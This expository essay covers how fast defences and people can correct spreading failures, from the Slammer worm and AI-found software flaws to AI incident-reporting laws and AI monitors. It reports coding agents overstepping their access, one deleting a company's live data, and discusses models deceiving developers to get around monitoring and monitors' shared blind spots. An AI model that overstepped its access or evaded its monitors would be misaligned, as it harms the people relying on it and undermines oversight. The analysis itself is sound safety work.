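The Slammer worm, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, appeared on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. A team that could clean 100 machines an hour would have had a capacity threshold of about a third of one machine, so it would have lost control as soon as the outbreak began.

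A longer study by the same researchers, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), explains why the worm spread so quickly. The whole worm fitted into one small packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for replies. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for its targets to answer, and the number of machines it infected took 37 minutes to double.

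After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were sending more than 55 million packets a second, and many networks could carry no more. New copies had to compete with old ones for the same connections, which slowed the worm's spread. This self-limitation protected few machines, since the worm still reached nearly all the vulnerable ones, at least 75,000 in total. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, and most of the damage came from the congestion, which cut off whole sites, put cash machines out of action and disrupted an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

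Errors in the program did not contain the outbreak either, since a fault that limits each copy does not necessarily limit all the copies together. The program's author made two mistakes in the routine that picked random addresses, so many copies could reach only part of the Internet. But each copy took its starting point from its machine's clock, and Moore and colleagues calculate that many copies together would probably have covered every address.

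Network operators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many had set up filters to block the worm's packets. The filters reduced the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it was easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little other important traffic. If it had used the channel for web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

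Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in 2002, and Slammer infected only machines whose owners had not installed it.

### How fast an automatic defence would have to be

In the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations in *Internet Quarantine* to find out what it would take to contain a worm. They started with one modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten addresses a second, chosen at random from about 4.3 billion. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They required this in 95% of simulated outbreaks, because some worms spread faster than average by chance.

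In a comparison of two defences against a computer worm, *blacklisting* was fully effective only if it reacted within 20 minutes, but *content filtering* could take up to two hours to react. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any message containing the worm's code, whichever machine sends it.

The 20-minute figure is roughly the average time an infected machine takes to find a victim, since it makes ten attempts a second and each has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of reaching a vulnerable machine. If the defence blocks each machine within 20 minutes of infection, each infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering can take longer because the first infection supplies the information needed to block all the others.

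To contain a worm that tries 1,000 addresses a second, content filtering has to start within about two minutes. By the same arithmetic, the number of infected machines would double about every eight seconds. Slammer spread at about that rate, so defenders had roughly two minutes to start filtering it.

These deadlines assume that every machine on the Internet takes part in the defence. When a more realistic three-quarters of customer networks filtered their traffic and reacted within two hours, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 40 largest Internet providers held it below 5%, because most traffic passes through them.

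Against a worm ten times as fast, however, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, no matter how quickly they reacted. They covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm spread along the rest, so past a certain speed, gaps in coverage matter more than delay.

Moore and colleagues also describe a proposal to limit how quickly each machine may contact new ones. If deployed everywhere, the limit could make a worm spread up to ten times more slowly without disturbing most legitimate traffic. This would give other correctors much more time, though it would not stop an outbreak. The trading pause in the Flash Crash may have helped for the same reason.

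The same calculation would apply to an AI failure that spread, but nobody knows how fast it would grow. A large model takes much longer to copy than Slammer's 404-byte packet. A harmful instruction that agents passed to each other could be almost as short as that packet, although each agent would need time to read it and act.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

People take much longer than any of these deadlines to make repairs. During the Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days to repair most of the affected machines, and thousands were still unrepaired six weeks later. Prevention therefore depends on finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them.

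AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites one count of 97,664 flaws published in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by then. Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that the firm thinks researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

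Fixes do not always keep pace with the discovery of flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its models to look for flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the project had recorded 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to the maintainers of the affected software, and its public register marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck, the source of these figures, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic added about 215 findings a day and one fix roughly every four days.

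This comparison understates how much has been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, including some they fixed without replying to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 findings the dashboard counts as reported. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the models on their own software, and these figures don't include their repairs. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a reason to criticize a rival source.

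The bottleneck is mostly human checking. By 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the work to people who may have even less time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity.

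Unfixed flaws accumulate rather than spread, since one flaw does not create another, but a backlog of them becomes more dangerous with time. VulnCheck found that the number of Glasswing findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. If other researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers can probably find some of them too.

According to KIberblick, VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of security flaws, about 1.4%. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*, an article from July 2026, puts the share at 1.3% for flaws found with AI. This is some evidence that AI has not mainly been finding the most dangerous flaws. But at a steady 1.4%, twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited, about 1,370 instead of 670. The share could also rise later, because attackers need time to work through new discoveries.

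### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

The correction had been slow to start. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of the flaws back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's security team knew of no way to use the flaw to take over a server and feared that the wrong repair would break other software, so work stalled and restarted for months. In August 2026 a review by AI companies raised the alarm. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, adds that researchers had used AI to develop working attacks.

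The developers planned to release the fixes on Thursday 22 October, but word leaked on Tuesday and they released them on Wednesday instead, as Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) recounts. Organisations around the world rushed to install them, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release.

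The fixes came before any mass attack. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October, but there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. Four days later, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

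It is harder to say how much of the calm was due to the patching. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The best evidence comes from decoy servers that a researcher deliberately left unpatched, which amount to a small removal test. Attackers broke in 35 times, so the danger was real. But the researcher had made the decoys easy to attack, and security experts had seen no method that worked reliably on a wide range of servers, so the difficulty of the attack probably explains part of the calm. A security company had privately built a version that it said worked on ordinary servers, so attackers might have done the same with more time.

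About two months passed between the alarm in August and the fixes. That was fast enough against attackers who had not yet made their methods reliable, but it would be far too slow against a worm like Slammer. The fixes were also incomplete. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another PHP flaw that reopened the route of attack.

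### Damage from hurried correction

Correcting faster can also cause harm. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said it had no sign that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them.

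Hurried patching probably explains some of the recent outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA linked their outages to repairs for flaws that AI had found. Such patches can fail because they change core parts of a system, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both reports rely mostly on statements by officials and outside experts, so they are weak evidence about any particular outage. The organisations responsible also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because it makes them look diligent rather than negligent.

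Whether to hurry depends on how the cost of waiting compares with the risk of acting hastily. Suppose a company thinks there is a 0.1% chance each day that attackers will use a flaw to do $10 million of damage. Waiting costs it $10,000 a day on average. If an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, installing it immediately costs $20,000 on average. Testing that would catch the fault is worthwhile if it takes one day, but not if it takes three. If attacks begin to spread and the daily chance rises to 1%, waiting costs $100,000 a day, and the company should install the patch at once.

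At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, about 986 of every 1,000 flaws will never lead to an attack. A company that rushes every patch risks outages mostly to fix flaws that nobody would have used. It can't know in advance exactly which ones those are, but it can rush patches for flaws that attackers are already using or that strangers can reach over the Internet, and test the other patches properly.

### AI on the defenders' side

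AI also helps correctors. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that by June about 50 organisations in the project had found more than 10,000 flaws, mostly by scanning their own software. PHP's developers might have left their flaw unfixed for longer if the AI review had not shown how serious it was.

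Careful checking can also raise the share of findings that get fixed. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search in which every report includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This suggests that maintainers respond well to reports they can trust, though the figure is KIberblick's own and the approach may not work for 38,000 findings.

Defenders gain most if they use this help before an attack starts. A worm that picks addresses at random grows in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines, so patching half of them halves its growth rate. In the example with hourly doubling, this would extend the time available from about 7 hours to 16, while doubling the clean-up team would extend it only to about 8.

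Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and unlike defenders, they don't have to check that a repair leaves other software working or persuade thousands of organisations to install it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still regard repair as the bottleneck. Even for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, organisations typically take three months to install the patch, according to research by the credit-rating firm Moody's that Poireault's magazine reported in October 2026.

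## Could today's correctors handle AI failures of a new kind?

An unfamiliar failure usually takes longer to correct than a familiar one, because people have to work out what is wrong before they can fix it. Network operators had dealt with worms before Slammer, and within an hour many of them were blocking its packets. In 1865 the British government took more than six weeks to recognise cattle plague officially, partly because the first expert to examine the animals couldn't identify the disease.

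### What novelty costs the immune system

Doctors can measure how much novelty slows the immune system by comparing a body's first and later encounters with the same germ. Immunology textbooks typically put the wait for antibodies at 5 to 10 days after a first encounter and 1 to 3 days after a later one.

Most of the difference comes from finding the right cells and multiplying them. The body keeps an enormous variety of T cells and antibody-producing cells, each of which recognises only a few molecular shapes. Perhaps one T cell in 100,000, or fewer, recognises a given new germ. Suppose the body starts with 100 suitable cells, needs a million, and the cells double every 12 hours. Reaching a million takes about 13 doublings, or 6.6 days. If 10,000 of those cells survive as memory cells after the infection, the next response takes half as many doublings, or 3.3 days. Real memory cells also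 start working sooner, so the actual response is faster still.

A germ that doubles twice a day multiplies about 16,000-fold in seven days but only 16-fold in two, so the longer wait can take an infection past its capacity threshold.

People usually survive the wait because part of the immune system doesn't need to identify the germ. Within hours, this *innate* immunity produces general defences such as inflammation and fever. These can damage healthy tissue, but they slow many germs that are new to the body.

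Experience can also mislead. Dengue viruses come in four types, and a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe than the first. The leading explanation is that antibodies against the first type stick to the second without disabling it, and help it enter cells. A developer who mistakes a new failure for a familiar one could likewise apply a fix that makes it worse.

Outside the body, finding a remedy can take less time than testing and producing it. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Britain began the first mass vaccination with a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the eleven months in between, so a much cleverer designer would have saved very little time.

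### How many responses a corrector needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a general limit on correctors in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His *law of requisite variety* holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter.

Suppose a machine has six possible faults, which push a gauge to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. An operator can either leave the gauge alone or subtract 3. If the operator leaves the first three readings alone and subtracts 3 from the others, the gauge always ends at 1, 2 or 3. This reduces six outcomes to three, the fewest that two responses allow. In general, the smallest possible number of outcomes is the number of faults divided by the number of responses. To hold the gauge at 1 every time, the operator needs six responses, which subtract 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a new fault pushes the gauge to 7, none of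 those six responses can bring it back to 1.

The law applies only when a single response gives different results for different faults. Switching the machine off is an important exception because it gives the same result for every fault, so it works even against faults nobody has thought of. Similarly, OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of ChatGPT and restore the old model without needing a full explanation of what had gone wrong with the new one.

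Somebody still has to notice that something is wrong, and switching off an agent does not restore what it has deleted. A developer also can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded. Switching off a system does more harm as people come to depend on it. If a hospital can't work without its AI, the staff need a way to correct the fault while the system keeps running, and Ashby's count applies again.

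### What the reporting laws require

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious failures. The table shows the main duties in the European Union, California and New York.

| Duty to report | Usual deadline | Shortest deadline | Can the authority order a halt? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days | 2 days | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
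| EU, most powerful general models | Up to 15 days | 2 days | Yes | In force |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours | Not under this law | In force |
| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours | Not because of an incident | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (quoted in draft guidance, European Commission, 2025). Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 73*), companies have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts infrastructure or is a widespread breach of EU law. The national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, and EU product law allows it to ban or recall a dangerous product. If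 both used all the time allowed, the authority would act 22 days after the company learned of an ordinary serious incident and 9 days after the company learned of a disrupted power grid.

This duty covers only "high-risk" AI systems, and it applies to almost nothing yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define those systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

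The same regulation gives strong powers to the AI Office, a part of the Commission that will supervise most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, restrict or recall it, and impose fines. But if a national authority suspects a breach and asks for help, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

The law firm Freshfields notes that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty, under another article of the Act, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a first report is due in 2 to 15 days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline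 for a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. Under the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine one that refuses. This is the only power in the table that can halt an AI model and is already in force.

California's law is narrower. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of event to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

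- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's inner parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which for a single incident means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control
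- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Under the California test, only deception is reportable before anyone is hurt. An incoherent model does not scheme against its developer, so its failures would normally become reportable only after an injury or a catastrophe. None of the six AI failures examined earlier appears to meet the test.

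Developers have 15 days to report. If lives are at imminent risk, they have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a halt. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a failure to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers.

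New York's RAISE Act uses the same four triggers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement about ownership and contacts before operating a model in the state, but this requirement gives the office no general power to stop a model that has failed.

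### Stopping failures or learning from them

The American laws are mainly for learning from failures. This is reasonable, because a developer can switch off its own model faster than a state office could understand the problem. Courts and police also keep their ordinary powers. But if a developer doesn't notice a failure or is unwilling to stop the model, a report will come too late or not at all. Grok's antisemitic posts lasted 16 hours and the accounting agent's loop lasted less than an hour, so both ended before a report would have been due, even under New York's usual deadline.

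Developers will also be slow to learn from each other's failures. A memory cell helps only the body that made it, and these laws similarly do little to spread lessons between companies. Both states keep incident reports confidential. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Another developer might wait a year to read about a failure it could have prevented, and the summary might leave out the details it needs. Publishing detailed reports could show attackers what to do, but regulators could warn other developers privately.

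### Washington and the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order aims for a "minimally burdensome national standard" rather than "50 discordant State ones". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies need the courts or Congress to act. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By its own terms, California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it.

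The states have continued anyway. Illinois has joined California and New York, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report argues that mandatory transparency is the right start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Like Minsky's thwarting systems, such laws will have to keep changing to stay useful. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, though the elections could also lead to a federal standard. That standard could create a national regulator able to halt a model, or it could replace the states' requirements with weaker ones.

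### The case for expecting society to cope

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They place a similar course for AI in the middle of the range of possible futures, but don't give it a probability.

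Their main reason is that better AI methods affect the world only after companies build products with them and people change how they work. Safety concerns slow this down where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, made by the company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in finding cases doctors have missed.

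Habits slow adoption too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Developers also have to learn from the real world only as fast as is safe. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in hours, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades.

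This leaves time for correction. Regulators can respond to accidents, as they did when they introduced new trading pauses after the 2010 Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Companies would let an AI make important decisions only after it had proved reliable on lesser ones, and companies with poor safety records would lose customers.

Since nobody can foresee every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor centre policy on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Resilience measures include defences that work whatever caused the harm, and better information about incidents. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one model would then affect everyone who relied on it.

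Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI failures to end on their own. Their optimism depends on correctors having enough time and on people continuing to use them.

### How the optimistic case fits 2026

The premise that companies grant power gradually looks weakest. PocketOS never decided to let its coding agent delete live data, but the agent found a token whose powers nobody at the company understood. The financial company in Mandiant's report deliberately let an agent change its billing databases, and one corrupted value disrupted live transactions. These are only two cases, but they show that an AI can gain consequential access before anyone has shown that it deserves it.

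Slow adoption also gives less protection once people already use a system. ChatGPT took years to reach 500 million users, but OpenAI released the flattering update in two days. Average work hours are also a poor guide to the risk from a single agent, because the damage depends on what it can access.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as an example of the limits that slow AI down. The EU has since postponed those requirements, which shows that such a limit can change when complying becomes expensive. The postponement doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they also reported credible worries that such rules were too burdensome.

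The record on learning from accidents is better. Railway made deletions reversible after the PocketOS case, though not after the similar loss that preceded it. American regulators approved trading pauses for individual shares about five weeks after the Flash Crash. But the next crash, on 24 August 2015, was different. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and the newer pauses halted trading nearly 1,300 times that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Many traders thought the halts made it harder to price the funds.

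Resilience fits the evidence well. Railway's snapshot rescued PocketOS even though nobody had foreseen that failure, and a backup would have worked just as well against a fire or a thief. But the real world limits how fast correctors can work, as it does AI. Maintainers still have to test repairs, just as vaccine makers have to test vaccines.

The optimistic case is therefore most convincing for failures that are small, visible and likely to recur in much the same form. People can learn from an accident only if they survive it, so the case is less convincing for a new failure that is very large the first time it happens.

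### If institutions need people less

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that correctors will remain willing to correct. Jan Kulveit and colleagues dispute this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. If AI does most of this instead, institutions will have less reason to respond to the public. This could happen even if no AI seized power or had a harmful goal.

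Taxes are one example of how this might work. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a bad policy that makes a tenth of workers lose their jobs costs it 8% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wage taxes provide only 10% of revenue, the same policy costs it 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare the second case to states that live on oil money, which are often less accountable to their citizens.

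The same change could weaken correctors of AI. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model after widespread complaints. It had a commercial reason to listen because it needs users. A company that earned most of its money from other companies' AI agents would have less reason to listen to the public. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, politics and culture might all drift in the same direction, so people could not rely on one to correct another. For example, rich companies could lobby for weaker regulation and pay for the media that would have criticised it.

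Some critics reply that people would keep their votes and property. Norway has great oil wealth and still has one of the most responsive governments in the world, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. This is good evidence that institutions can survive when a government loses one reason to depend on its citizens, but Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials.

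Others expect people to remain useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the tasks machines take over will lose value and that people will move to other tasks. AI could also strengthen citizens by explaining a proposed law to them or writing their complaints. But it would help large organisations too, and they can afford far more of it.

The slow pace might give people time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each step would look sensible to whoever took it, and that a company or country that held back would fall behind its rivals. But countries with competing economies still maintain some costly safeguards, such as limits on pollution and working hours, though usually after long political fights in which workers and voters had some power.

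*Gradual Disempowerment* offers an argument with historical comparisons, and nobody can yet remove a state's need for its people and see what happens. The paper gives some reason to doubt that a corrector that works today will still work in twenty years, but it says little about whether correctors would cope with a new failure next month.

### Correctors that are themselves AI

An AI corrector could remove much of the delay. A second model could have read the command that deleted PocketOS's data and blocked it before it ran. Such a checker works almost like a preset limit, but it may also recognise a danger nobody has listed.

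False alarms make this harder. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will raise about 10,100 alarms a day. Only 95 of them, fewer than one in 100, will be real. If people have to check every alarm, the company will again have to wait for them. If the monitor blocks every action it flags, it will stop about 10,000 harmless ones a day, and employees may well switch it off.

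Similar models may also share blind spots. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 8% of dangerous actions are of a kind that none of them can detect, and each monitor still misses 10% in total, all three miss slightly more than 8%, about 80 times as many. Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would barely reduce that figure.

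Real models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies made them. Those models are now old, and answering test questions is different from monitoring an agent, but companies still train their models on much of the same text.

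People share blind spots as well. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, then ran every version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case more than 1,200 times, far more often than if their mistakes had been independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers got the same parts wrong. Human reviewers may therefore miss some of what AI monitors miss, though probably not all of it.

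Shared blind spots matter most when a kind of failure is new, because none of the monitors will have seen an example. Models may also learn to behave in ways their monitors don't detect, much as the tumours that survive are the ones the immune system recognises least well.

Companies can reduce the risk by combining checks that work in different ways. A second model might judge whether a payment makes sense, while a spending cap stops the agent at $500 whatever the second model concludes. The cap cannot detect a clever fraud or a subtle mistake, but it limits the loss even when the failure is of a new kind.
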